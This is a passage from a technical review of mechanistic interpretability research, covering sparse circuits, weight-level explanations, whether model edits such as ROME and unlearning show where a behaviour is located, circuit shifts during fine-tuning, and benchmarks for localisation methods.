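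Gao and colleagues do not expect such sparse models ever to match dense ones in efficiency, and they rule out training leading models this way. They had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge a year later.

### When a small circuit misrepresents the model

Drori also tested whether the pruned circuits do what the full model does. One test used a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "when" after "when rita went to the woods," and "is" after the same sentence about Leo. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got this right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, with "she" and "he", took about 10 nodes. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed more nodes, but if pruning can find a circuit for a task that makes no sense, it can also find one that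 does a sensible task differently from the full model.

Some pruned circuits differed from the full model. In the full model, one head attends strongly to the name, but in the pruned circuit it attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because it keeps only value channels whose activations are near zero everywhere except at names. Pruning also changed what some other nodes represent.

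The clearest failure was that many pruned circuits did not generalise. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the next word should be "him", for Leo. Drori pruned only on sentences in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits used this wrong rule and failed when both names had the same gender. The full model handled 81% of such sentences correctly.

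Drori used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, but acknowledges that mean ablation might have been more faithful. Drori's models also had only two layers, while most of OpenAI's had eight. Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. Gao and colleagues report a related weakness in their own circuits, which were much harder to keep working when the discarded nodes took random values from other text instead of their averages. The adversarial masks developed for parameter decomposition would be a stricter test.

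Moderate sparsity may not be enough to produce circuits that the model needs. Yan and colleagues trained a model the size of GPT-2 small with about 68% of its weights set to zero. On two of four tasks, ablating the circuits they found barely hurt performance or even improved it. They ranked units using gradients instead of training masks, so their search method may also explain this result.

### Bridges to a dense model

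Most models that people want to understand are dense, so Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a "bridge" before each attention and MLP block. Each bridge has an encoder that maps the dense model's residual stream to the sparse model's, and a decoder that maps it back.

Training combines the usual prediction loss with three others. One penalises translation errors. The other two penalise KL divergence between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrid runs, which begin in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other. Each hybrid run crosses only once, because a model with L blocks has 2ᴸ possible mixtures.

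A researcher can then find a meaningful channel in the sparse model and make the corresponding change in the dense one:

change to dense activation = strength × (channel's value on the other prompt − its value on this prompt) × decoder's direction for that channel

Strength ranges from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full difference). Gao and colleagues tried this on two tasks, using models with four layers each. In the first, they shifted a channel that records the type of quotation mark from double to single, and the dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. In the second, they shifted a channel that marks lines beginning with words such as "if" or "while", which end in a colon. This made the dense model more likely to put a colon after "return True", but the effect was weaker than in the first task.

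These results show that the translated directions influence the dense model's output, but not that the dense model computes the type of mark with two neurons and one head. The training objective rewards agreement at the bridges, but the two models could still take different steps between them. Gao and colleagues chose both channels by hand and call the work preliminary.

### Explaining single weights on all inputs

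A circuit shows what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else on other text. In July 2026, researchers tested whether a short rule could describe where in a model's full training text a single weight matters.

Researchers set one weight to zero, ran the model on a large sample of text and recorded where its predictions changed most. A language model then read those passages and proposed up to 100 rules, each a short Python function. For example, one rule for a weight in OpenAI's sparse model checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

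Each rule had to pass two checks. The first restores the weight only where the rule applies and measures:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight partly restored − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

If removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0004 and restoring it only where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.0001, recovery is 0.75, the minimum to pass. The second check restores the weight only where the rule does *not* apply, and recovery must be at most 0.25. A rule that applied almost everywhere would pass both checks trivially, so the researchers rejected any rule that covered more than half of the tokens. They scored the remaining rules on text that had not been used to write them.

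The researchers tested OpenAI's sparse model, one of Drori's sparse models, a dense model from Drori with the same design and training data, and Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense language model. In the sparse models, between 12% and 31% of the weights had a rule that worked. In the dense models, a few percent passed on one sample of new text, but almost none passed when the researchers repeated the test on ten samples.

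The rules for some weights needed context from earlier tokens. For example, one weight in the circuit for quotation marks matters only inside an open string, which can't be identified from the current token alone. The best rule that used only the current token scored −0.98, and the passing score was 0.75. A rule that could also use the previous eight tokens scored 0.83.

Single weights also show distinctions that are not visible in a neuron's activation. One neuron in OpenAI's model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Several of these weights matter for different kinds of number, such as one-, two- or three-digit numbers.

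Changing the language model that wrote the rules moved the percentages by up to 30 points, although the sparse models always scored higher than the dense ones. The rules also describe when a weight matters, but not what it computes. The comparison puts dense models at a disadvantage because a typical weight in them has such a small effect that noise can hide it. A dense model might still have understandable parts that each involve thousands of weights, as parameter decomposition assumes.

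### From a sparse model to an ordinary one

The argument that results from sparse models carry over to dense ones relies on superposition, the idea that a dense model is a compressed version of a larger sparse network. If so, training a sparse model directly could reveal much the same mechanisms without the compression. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a model with ordinary weights but allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block to be active at a time. When they compressed one of these blocks by training a smaller dense block to imitate it, each dense neuron mixed the roles of about 150 of the original neurons.

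Gao and colleagues also found that sparse and dense models predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random starts. This is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because some tokens are hard to predict by any method. Dense models of similar ability also closed long nested lists with too few brackets, which is stronger evidence because the mistake is unusual and Gao and colleagues had predicted it from the sparse circuit.

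An experiment on a dense model partly supports the idea but also complicates it. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread) rewrites a one-layer model with 2.9 million weights as the direct effects of its tokens, positions and features on each other and on the output. This gives about 331 million "virtual" weights, many of which are by-products of compression. For example, the largest one from the token "IN" to the output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1.

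So a sparser network seems to underlie the dense one, but it is large. The remaining 15% is about 50 million virtual weights, 17 times as many weights as the model started with. The researchers suspect that a better choice of features would reduce the number.

The main argument against applying these results to dense models is that sparsity may change which method a model learns. Sparse models have few connections, so training may be less likely to produce the backup heads and overlapping routes that make dense models hard to analyse. A circuit could then describe the sparse model correctly but miss much of what a dense model does on the same task. The tasks studied so far are also very simple, and Gao and colleagues accept that more capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description.

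A circuit from a sparse model is therefore best treated as a hypothesis about the dense model, to be tested by ablating parts of the dense model or predicting its mistakes. Making an existing model sparser would narrow the gap between the two. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a method that removes most of a trained model's attention connections between tokens while keeping its original loss, and the resulting circuits were orders of magnitude smaller. The method leaves the weights dense, and the extra training may change how the model carries out a behaviour.

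## Editing a location as evidence that the behaviour is there

Researchers often check a proposed location by editing it. If a method picks out layer 6 as the place where a model recalls a fact, and rewriting the weights in layer 6 changes the fact, the method seems to have been right. Written out in full, this argument has three premises:

1. A localisation method picks location L for behaviour B.
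2. An edit at L changes B in the intended way.
3. The edit would probably have failed if B had been somewhere else.

The conclusion is that B was at L. Most studies give evidence for the first two premises and assume the third, but the strength of the argument depends on the third. Suppose edits succeed 99% of the time at the right location and 33% of the time elsewhere. A success at L then triples the odds that L is the right location. If edits succeed 96% of the time elsewhere, a success at L multiplies the odds by only 1.03.

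### ROME, an edit based on tracing

Meng and colleagues followed their causal tracing experiments with an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME changes only the down matrix W of one MLP block, which it treats as a memory that turns keys into values. The key k is the list of neuron activations at the last token of a subject such as "The Space Needle". The value Wk is what the block adds to the residual stream at that token.

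To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first searches for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris". It then changes the matrix:

new W = W + (v − Wk)rᵀ

Here r is a vector chosen so that r · k = 1. Given the key k, the new matrix outputs Wk + (v − Wk), which is v. Given another key k′, its output changes by (r · k′)(v − Wk), so the edit barely affects other subjects as long as r · k′ is close to zero. ROME uses statistics about the keys of many other subjects to choose an r that keeps these products small.

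Meng and colleagues chose the layer to edit from tracing results averaged over many facts. For GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the default is layer 6. Edits to that layer work very well, which looks like confirmation that the facts were located there.

### Tracing results and edit success in GPT-J

Hase, Bansal and colleagues carried out the first large test of this idea in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, traced each fact separately, and edited each one at nine layers spread through the model. A typical edit made the model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. They measured success by how much of the possible gain in probability the false answer achieved:

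rewrite score = (probability after the edit − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

If an edit raises the probability of "Sweden" from 0.02 to 0.90, the score is 0.88 / 0.98, or about 0.90. The tracing experiment restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers and used the highest recovery score across tokens.

Facts with a high tracing score at layer 6 were slightly harder to edit at that layer, with a correlation of −0.13 between tracing score and editing success. They should have been easier to edit there if a fact is easiest to edit where the model stores it. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit early-to-middle layers, and these edits worked even though the tracing scores for many facts peaked well outside those layers, some in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20.

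Hase and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in rewrite scores they could predict (R², where 1 means all of it). The edited layer alone gave an R² of 0.947, and adding the tracing score raised it to 0.948.

These two figures somewhat exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last, so the 0.947 probably reflects mainly the difference between the last layer and the rest. That left little variation for tracing to explain. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer is a fairer comparison, because the choice of layer explained only 0.756 of the variation in its scores. Adding the tracing score raised this to 0.758.

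The result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second set of facts, and when the researchers located facts by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them. To test whether the result arose because every fact is spread over so many layers that any edit hits part of it, they looked at the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Tracing still added almost nothing, raising R² from 0.927 to 0.929.

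ROME's averages are close to the 99% and 96% in the opening example. If we read ROME's averages as success rates, a successful ROME edit at layer 6 is almost no evidence that the fact was in layer 6.

#### Edits that resemble tracing more closely

Overwriting a fact may be the wrong edit to compare with tracing, which restores a true answer instead of inserting a false one. Hase and colleagues therefore designed four other editing tasks. They tried each task with ROME, with MEMIT, and with fine-tuning of one layer or five. The last column gives the most that tracing added to R² under any of the four methods:

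| Task | Goal of the edit | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | Raise the probability of "Sweden" | 0.002 |
| Tracing reversal | Raise the answer that the model gives when noise hides the subject | 0.015 |
| Fact erasure | Lower the probability of "Spain" | 0.003 |
| Fact amplification | Raise the probability of "Spain" further | 0.011 |
| Fact forcing | Raise the probability of "Spain" while noise hides the subject | 0.032 |

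Fact forcing has the same noisy input and the same goal as causal tracing, and it was the only task with a noticeable link. When five layers were fine-tuned, adding the tracing results raised R² from 0.634 to 0.666. Fact amplification promotes the same answer without noise and showed a weaker link, so the researchers attribute the difference to the noise. But fact forcing has little practical use, and even for this task an editor would do better to pick one early-to-middle layer for every fact than to follow the tracing results. Tracing was almost useless for fact erasure, which is much closer to what developers want from unlearning.

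Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what five or ten other layers add to the residual stream. If so, many layers could store a given fact, and training happens to use only some of them. They admit this is puzzling, because later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones.

They do not conclude that tracing is worthless, because it drew attention to the last token of the subject, and ROME works better on average when it targets that token rather than another. The best layer to edit depends on the measure. Editing late layers generally did less damage to the model's other descriptions of the subject, but other measures favoured earlier layers.

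### Truthfulness in 16 chosen heads, or in any 16

The experiments on GPT-J show that edits can work in many layers, but not whether a small, carefully chosen set of components is special. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* using inference-time intervention, an existing method for making a model more truthful.

One experiment used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The researchers trained a probe for each head to tell from its output whether an answer was true, and kept the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. For each of these heads, they computed the difference between its average outputs on true and false answers, and added a multiple of that difference to the head's output while the model wrote.

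Wang and Veitch multiplied the average truthfulness of the answers by their average informativeness, so that a model could not score well by avoiding the questions. Editing the 16 chosen heads clearly beat editing random sets of 16 (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. Many researchers would stop there and report that truthfulness is located in the chosen heads.

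But the probe and the edit both depend on the same activations. If a head's average output is nearly the same for true and false answers, the probe will probably do badly, and the difference between the averages, which the edit uses, will be mostly noise. The edit then fails at that head even if a better one would have worked. Editing random heads may therefore have worked less well because the method of computing the edit was poorly suited to them.

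#### How the optimised edit works

To remove this handicap, Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Each training example pairs a true answer with a false answer to the same question. The gain of an answer is the logarithm of its probability after the edit divided by its probability before. Training minimises the average of:

(gain of the true answer − gain of the false answer − 1/(2τ))²

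The constant τ sets how far the edit should shift the balance. If τ is 0.5, the target is 1, which means making the true answer about 2.7 times as probable relative to the false one as it was before. Because the target is finite, training does not keep pushing the two answers apart, which should limit damage to the rest of the model's behaviour.

The edit adds one term to the output of an attention block. Let o be the outputs of all the heads in the layer, joined into one long vector, and let W be the block's output matrix. The new term is:

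(a · o) × Wb

The vector b determines what the edit adds, and a · o determines how much it adds at each token. Training adjusts both a and b. Wang and Veitch confine the edit to certain heads by keeping b at zero outside those heads' positions. The same formula describes a rank-one change to W and a change to the outputs of the chosen heads, so it connects weight editing with activation editing.

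With all heads available, the trained edit made the model almost perfectly truthful and informative, and did far better than the simple edit. Wang and Veitch took this as the best result any edit could achieve. A trained edit on the 16 chosen heads came close to it. A trained edit on 16 random heads often came close too, including on the same random sets that had done badly before.

They then edited one head at a time. Of 24 heads picked at random, editing any one of five worked as well as editing the full model, and probes on those five were all inaccurate. If the same rate held throughout the model, about 200 heads would pass the editing test for being the location of truthfulness. A sample of 24 is too small for a reliable estimate, but five heads are enough to show that the test doesn't identify a unique location.

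The simple edit did not distinguish whether editing a head can control the behaviour from whether a crude method can find that edit. Once training had found a good edit for each set of heads, the chosen heads no longer had an advantage in the text the model wrote. The third premise fails here, because edits work just as well at locations that nobody had reason to pick.

#### What the random heads leave open

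The trained edit is only partly local, because the restriction applies to b but not to a. When an edit writes through one head, the outputs of all 32 heads in its layer can still determine when it acts. A single-head edit trains 4,096 numbers in a and 128 in b. Wang and Veitch note that a constant could replace a · o, but they kept the flexible version because they wanted the best possible edit. The constant version would be a stricter test of whether one head is enough.

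A trained edit can also introduce a signal that the head never carried. The simple edit uses a difference already present in the head's outputs, so in principle its success is better evidence of what the model represents there. When edits at random heads also succeed, being able to steer the model through the chosen heads is no evidence that those heads carry information about truth, though they may still carry it.

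The chosen heads did keep a small advantage on multiple-choice scores, which compare the probabilities of fixed answers instead of judging what the model writes. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may be special for what the model "knows" rather than what it says, but they don't consider this rigorous evidence.

The experiment covers one model and one very broad behaviour. A narrow fact might have a compact location even if truthfulness does not. Still, one clear counterexample shows that a successful edit cannot by itself establish where a behaviour is located.

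### Unlearning aimed at fact lookup

The best evidence on the other side comes from a harder kind of edit, one that must also work when the question changes and survive further training. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) studied such edits in *Mechanistic Unlearning* and argue that whether an edit meets each condition depends on which stage of recall it targets.

In their account, the early MLP blocks that look up a fact are its sources, and the later heads and MLP blocks that extract it are relays. Methods that measure only effects on the output, such as causal tracing and attribution patching, may be biased towards the extraction components, so an edit based on them could leave the fact in the model.

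#### The experiments

Guo and colleagues tested Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B on whether each of 1,567 athletes plays basketball, baseball or football. They trained probes to predict the sport from each layer's activations and chose the MLP blocks in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in the other two models.

They also used a general collection of facts, which has too many possible answers for such probes. For this collection, they used path patching to find the components that directly affect the output, then the MLP blocks that affect it most strongly through those components.

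They fine-tuned only the chosen components, with a training objective that also protected other facts and ordinary text. For comparison, they did the same with components chosen by causal tracing, by attribution patching and at random, with equal numbers of trainable weights. They also trained all the MLP blocks and the whole model. One experiment tried to erase the sport of every basketball player:

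| Components trained | Still answers "basketball", original prompt | Still answers "basketball", multiple choice | Other athletes correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% |
| Random | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% |
| All MLP blocks | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% |

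The edit based on attribution patching appeared to work perfectly on the original prompt, but the model still picked basketball in 77% of multiple-choice questions. The edit had therefore blocked one way of giving the answer without removing the fact. After the lookup edit, the model picked basketball in only 11.0% of these questions, compared with 19.6% after training the whole model. This difference is much smaller than the lookup edit's advantage over attribution patching, and both rates are below the 25% expected from guessing among four sports.

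In another experiment, models were edited to associate 16 or 64 randomly selected athletes with new sports. On multiple-choice questions, models with lookup edits gave the new sport more often than models edited elsewhere, by a margin of more than 40%.

They then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half of these athletes and tested them on the other half. Learning one athlete's sport doesn't help a model predict another's, so if a model recovers the sports of the second half, the edit had probably left those facts in the weights. Models recovered as much as 63% after edits based on causal tracing, compared with about 20% after lookup edits. Probes could also still read the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers of models edited using causal tracing or attribution patching.

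#### Does it escape the objection?

An edit's success on rephrased questions seems to depend partly on its location, while its success on the original prompt does not. Guo and colleagues found that in all four of their main editing tasks, edits to fact-lookup components did better on multiple-choice questions than every alternative they tested, including edits to random components and random MLP blocks.

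The relearning result is much weaker support. Lookup edits still did best in the full comparison, but editing random components, random MLP blocks, all MLP blocks or the whole model was competitive. The gap between 63% and 20% therefore shows that causal tracing chose a poor place to edit, but not that the lookup layers are an exceptionally good one.

Some of the comparisons with random components have the same flaw that Wang and Veitch found in the simple edit. Guo and colleagues report that the best learning rate depended heavily on which components they trained. They tuned it for the lookup components, the causal-tracing components and the whole model, but reused the causal-tracing rate for random components. In the basketball experiment, the random edit left 95% of the original answers in place, so its poor multiple-choice score is weak evidence of what a well-tuned random edit could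 do. Random MLP blocks are a better control because they were trained at the rate tuned for the lookup edits.

Depth could also explain why the edit carries over to new formats. The lookup layers come early, so every later component that uses the athlete's name receives the edited signal, whether the prompt is a sentence or a multiple-choice question. An early edit could therefore carry over even if the original fact were stored elsewhere. Most randomly selected MLP blocks would be later in the model and lack this advantage. Training the attention weights in the same early layers would help separate the two explanations. Guo and colleagues found attention heads beyond layer 2 that affect how the model represents the sport, but did not include them in the edit.

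The experiments support the concern that output-based methods favour relays. For 16 of the general facts, attribution patching selected 50% of the weights in the extraction heads and 60% of those in the extraction MLP blocks, but only 9% of those in the lookup blocks. Causal tracing selected more evenly, at 30%, 30% and 36% respectively. These percentages rely on Guo and colleagues' division into lookup and extraction, so they show which components the other methods select but not whether the division is right.

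### Locations that shift during training

Edits by fine-tuning raise a further problem, since the training that tests a location can also change it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B throughout fine-tuning. They measured the effect of each connection between components on the output, then added up how much these effects changed:

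circuit distance = sum over all connections of |effect now − effect before training|

Attention usually shifted more than the MLP blocks. On a task of continuing a repeated pattern, the distance (in units of 0.00001) was 1.65 for attention and 0.84 for the MLP blocks. On a set of factual questions, the distances were 1.20 and 0.41.

Circuits shifted even when the researchers used only examples that the model already answered correctly. But accuracy on those examples fell by about 3 to 7 percentage points, so the shift may partly reflect damage rather than an ability moving elsewhere. Measurement noise may also contribute, since attention circuits found from two samples of the same data in the same model had rank correlations of only 0.80 to 0.85.

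Chen and colleagues then tested whether locations measured before training help decide which weights to train. They trained either 800 weight matrices from the starting model's circuit or 800 random ones with the same mix of attention and MLP matrices, and froze the rest. On arithmetic, both choices beat training everything, but the circuit matrices had no clear advantage over the random ones. When they varied the number of trained matrices from 500 to 4,000, accuracy stayed between 0.71 and 0.76 for the circuit matrices and between 0.72 and 0.75 for the random ones.

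Locations measured *after* training did help. The researchers fine-tuned the whole model, found its new circuit, and used that circuit to choose which components of the original model to train. Accuracy improved substantially on both arithmetic and the general task they wanted to preserve. So the choice of components can matter, but the useful components were those in the fine-tuned model's circuit, which differed from those in the original model's circuit.

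Factual knowledge was a partial exception. When they tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge, the error rate on the forgotten questions was 73.6% with measured components and 71.6% with random ones, compared with 95.5% and 95.2% for the repeated-pattern task. Chen and colleagues argue that studies of editing and unlearning overstate how well localisation works because they mostly test facts, which depend more on the slower-moving MLP blocks. That may help explain why Guo and colleagues succeeded with early MLP blocks. But this two-point lead over random components is far smaller than the differences they found on multiple choice.

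#### Predicting the location before training

Three of the same researchers then tried to predict where a behaviour would end up. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, first train the model very lightly, using 1% of the data and 1% of the normal learning rate. This gives a small weight change, Δ, that points in the direction training is likely to take. They then extend the change K times further and estimate how each component's attribution-patching score would change along the way:

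predicted score = current score + ½ × (slope at the start + slope after K × Δ) × K × Δ

The slope is the rate at which the score changes as the weights change. Suppose a component scores 0.10 now, and each step of size Δ adds 0.02 at the start and 0.04 at the far end, an average of 0.03. For K = 10 steps, the predicted score is 0.10 + 0.03 × 10 = 0.40. Nobody knows how far training will go, so the method averages the predictions over ten values of K.

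In Mistral-7B, they trained the 20% of individual weights with the highest scores and compared this with other ways of choosing:

| How the trained weights were chosen | Logic accuracy | Arithmetic accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 69.3% | 15.7% |
| At random | 88.3% | 43.8% |
| Scores in the starting model | 87.5% | 55.8% |
| Scores after the light training | 92.8% | 87.2% |
| Predicted scores | 98.5% | 98.8% |

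Scores from the starting model were no better than random choice for logic, but 12 percentage points better than random choice for arithmetic. Old locations are therefore sometimes useful, which is a milder conclusion than the one in *Navigating by Old Maps*.

The 15.7% for training all the weights suggests that the training settings account for some of these gaps. Chen and colleagues also ranked whole matrices and used LoRA, giving larger updates to the more important matrices. On arithmetic, full training then reached 71.8%, random choice 76.4%, the starting model's scores 83.5% and the predicted scores 100%. They used a standard learning rate across their experiments, but Wang and Veitch had found that edits to fewer heads worked better with higher rates, so a fixed rate may suit some choices of weights better than others.

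The shift during training creates a second gap in the original argument. Even if fine-tuning at L succeeds and later tests confirm that the behaviour depends on L, the training may have put the behaviour there.

### Success, failure and durability

A successful edit shows that changes at L can control the behaviour. How strongly it suggests that the behaviour was already there depends partly on how free the edit was to create something new. Training thousands of numbers at a random head can build a new way of steering the model. Swapping the numpy and pandas abbreviations left less room for that, because it reused directions the model already wrote. A successful edit is also stronger evidence when equally well-trained edits at other locations fail.

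A failed edit is weak evidence against a location unless the researcher has tried hard to find a better edit there. When Guo and colleagues edited 16 facts by training all of Gemma-7B, a learning rate of 0.000005 produced the new answer every time and preserved 98.8% of other facts. Training the same weights at a rate of 0.0001 produced the new answer 55.7% of the time and preserved 9.4% of other facts.

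An edit can also fail because its effect doesn't reach the output. ROME's scores fell below 96% only at GPT-J's last layer. The method targets the last token of the subject, and after the last layer no attention block remains to carry the change to the end of the prompt. If the subject comes earlier in the prompt, an edit at that layer should fail regardless of where the fact is stored.

An edit that survives rephrasing and relearning has probably done more than block one route to the answer. But the relearning test can separate good edits from bad ones only if it is neither too easy nor too hard. When Guo and colleagues edited models to assign all the players of one sport to golf, every model relearned the old sport completely, because half of the players were enough to reveal the answer for the rest. With the general facts, no model recovered more than 7%, so neither test could show which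 location was better to edit.

The competitive results from random components suggest that an edit can also be durable without correctly identifying where the fact was stored. Such an edit may be good enough for unlearning, but finding the source of a behaviour requires evidence from the model before it was edited.

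## How localisation claims are checked

Edits can succeed in the wrong place, so researchers need other ways to check whether a method has found the parts behind a behaviour. The most direct is to test the method on a model where they already know which parts are responsible, because someone trained the behaviour into chosen weights or built the model around a chosen circuit. For ordinary models, they have to compare the proposed parts with the whole model, and the result depends heavily on how they make the comparison.

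### Hiding a text in chosen neurons

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, made two benchmarks for finding memorised text. The injection benchmark uses 156 sentences that define things which became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and models whose training text is older. For each sentence, Chang and colleagues picked MLP neurons at random across all the layers. They trained only the weights that those neurons write with until the model could recite the sentence, and froze everything else. A localisation method then ranked the neurons in each layer, and its score was:

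recall = injected neurons among the top-ranked / all injected neurons

In GPT-2 XL, 0.1% of the neurons is about 307. If a method's top 0.1% includes 146 of the 307 injected neurons, its recall is about 47.5%.

The deletion benchmark uses texts that models memorised in their original training, such as poems, licence terms and postal addresses. Chang and colleagues collected 105 of them for GPT-2 XL and 505 for each of two Pythia models. They set the top-ranked neurons for one text to zero, then measured how many of its tokens the model still predicted correctly and whether it could still reproduce the other texts. They removed neurons instead of retraining them because, as the editing experiments showed, training can change a behaviour by altering weights that were not responsible for it.

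They tested five methods. One ablates each neuron separately, and another multiplies the size of a neuron's activation by the length of the vector it writes. A third, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients as the activations grow from zero to their normal values. The last two train a mask over all the neurons at once. Slimming allows mask values between 0 and 1, while Hard Concrete pushes them towards 0 or 1. Cao and colleagues used Hard Concrete masks on BERT.

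The table gives the results for GPT-2 XL, with 0.1% of the neurons injected in the first benchmark and the top 0.5% removed in the second:

| Method | Recall, top 0.1% | Recall, top 0.5% | Accuracy lost on the target text | Accuracy lost on other memorised texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 47.5% | 68.0% | 57.1 points | 4.8 points |
| Slimming | 35.4% | 69.5% | 57.8 points | 6.4 points |
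| Separate ablations | 14.3% | 31.9% | 46.1 points | 4.8 points |
| Integrated gradients | 13.8% | 29.7% | 40.8 points | 3.4 points |
| Activation size | 7.5% | 30.6% | 29.5 points | 4.7 points |
| Random neurons | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |

The two masks do better than the other methods on both benchmarks. Chang and colleagues think this is because masks weigh many neurons together, while the other methods score each neuron separately. The exact effect of removing each neuron alone did not reliably predict the effect of removing many together.

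Chang and colleagues report that both benchmarks rank the methods in the same order, but the agreement is weaker below the top two. In the Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, activation size found 52.5% of the injected neurons in its top 0.5%, compared with 30.2% for integrated gradients. Integrated gradients did better on the deletion benchmark, where it reduced accuracy by 30.3 points, compared with 25.5 for activation size.

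None of the methods cleanly isolated a single text. Removing the neurons for one address also damaged other addresses, and similar damage occurred across poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Either the methods picked the wrong neurons or the model uses the same neurons for related texts, and the deletion benchmark cannot show which.

The injected location is not perfectly certain either, because some of the trained neurons may contribute nothing. Chang and colleagues reduced this risk by injecting into 0.1% of the neurons instead of 1%. In GPT-2 XL, Hard Concrete's recall of the injected neurons rose from 29.7% (using the top 1%) to 47.5% (using the top 0.1%).

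The injection benchmark would not be a fair test of grafting or weight patching. The original and altered models differ only in the injected weights, so comparing the two models would identify them. A fairer version would also train other neurons on unrelated text, so that the method had to pick out the changes that matter for one sentence.

### Models with a built-in answer

Researchers can also compile a written program into a transformer's weights, so they know what each part does. Even then, the correct circuit can depend on the type of ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give the example of a program that calculates the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One connection in the compiled model supplies only the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling that connection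 from another prompt changes nothing, but setting it to zero removes information the program needs.

An earlier study had counted this connection as part of the true circuit, but the search methods it tested used resampling or an approximation to it, so they seemed to miss part of the circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the three methods to score connections, as the third already did. When they compared the results with the circuit that resampling requires, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

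InterpBench uses models trained to follow a known circuit. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, trained a model of this kind on the task with John and Mary. They scored each method by how often it ranks a connection inside the circuit above one outside it, so guessing would score about 0.5. The best gradient method scored 0.81, while exact patching of each connection scored 0.28. They suggest that exact patching gave uneven results because they ran it on fewer examples, as it is slow, and because it tests each connection separately.

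After the right parts are found, explaining the behaviour still requires working out what they do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses InterpBench models to test whether AI agents can do this.

#### Fixing the location during training

In gradient routing, developers decide in advance which weights each training example may update. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, tested a version in which repeated texts could update only one group of MLP neurons (the memorisation neurons) and other texts could update only the rest. The model learned more slowly than an ordinary one. Removing the memorisation neurons also made the model worse at predicting new text, and the damage grew as training went on, because the two groups had adapted to each other despite learning from different texts.

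Ghosal and colleagues then train a shared group of neurons on every text. Each repeated text also switches on its own set of extra neurons, called memorisation sinks, which stay off for all other texts. Training on other texts tends to erase a repeated text's details from the shared neurons but does not affect its sinks, so the details build up there.

One study trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights on ordinary text and repeated children's stories. Under standard training, the loss on the repeated stories was about 200 times lower than on unseen ones. Switching off the sinks, the neurons meant to hold the memorised stories, closed more than half of this gap, while the loss on other text matched that of a standard model. Some of the gap remained, so the shared neurons had memorised part of the stories too, and the location of the memorised text was only partly known even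 in a model designed to make it known.

#### How closely these cases resemble ordinary training

Artificial text that a model has memorised can be easier to remove than natural text. Ghosal and colleagues trained small models on 20,000 stories, plus another 100 repeated 128 times each. They trained other models with strings of random tokens attached to the repeated stories. Using integrated gradients, they could remove the memorised random strings with little damage to the model, but had difficulty removing ordinary memorised stories.

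They also prove that, in a simplified linear network, training is biased towards memorising a text using features that already serve general prediction. If the same is true of language models, localisation methods may do worse on ordinary memorised text than their scores on injected text suggest. The injection benchmark uses natural text, but freezing the other weights forces the network to store that text separately, which ordinary training might never do.

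A compromise is to control the training text but let training determine which weights store it. *HUBBLE* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained pairs of models at two sizes, 1 billion and 8 billion weights. One model in each pair was trained on ordinary web text, and the other on the same text with book passages, biographies and test questions added. The researchers randomly chose how often each of these extra texts appeared, from 0 to 256 times. They therefore know how often a model saw each text, but not which weights store it. The texts that appeared 0 times could serve as controls in a deletion test, since the model has no memory of them to remove.

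### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

When researchers do not know the right answer, they usually begin with faithfulness, which measures how well a proposed circuit reproduces the behaviour of the full model. Mueller and colleagues define it as:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

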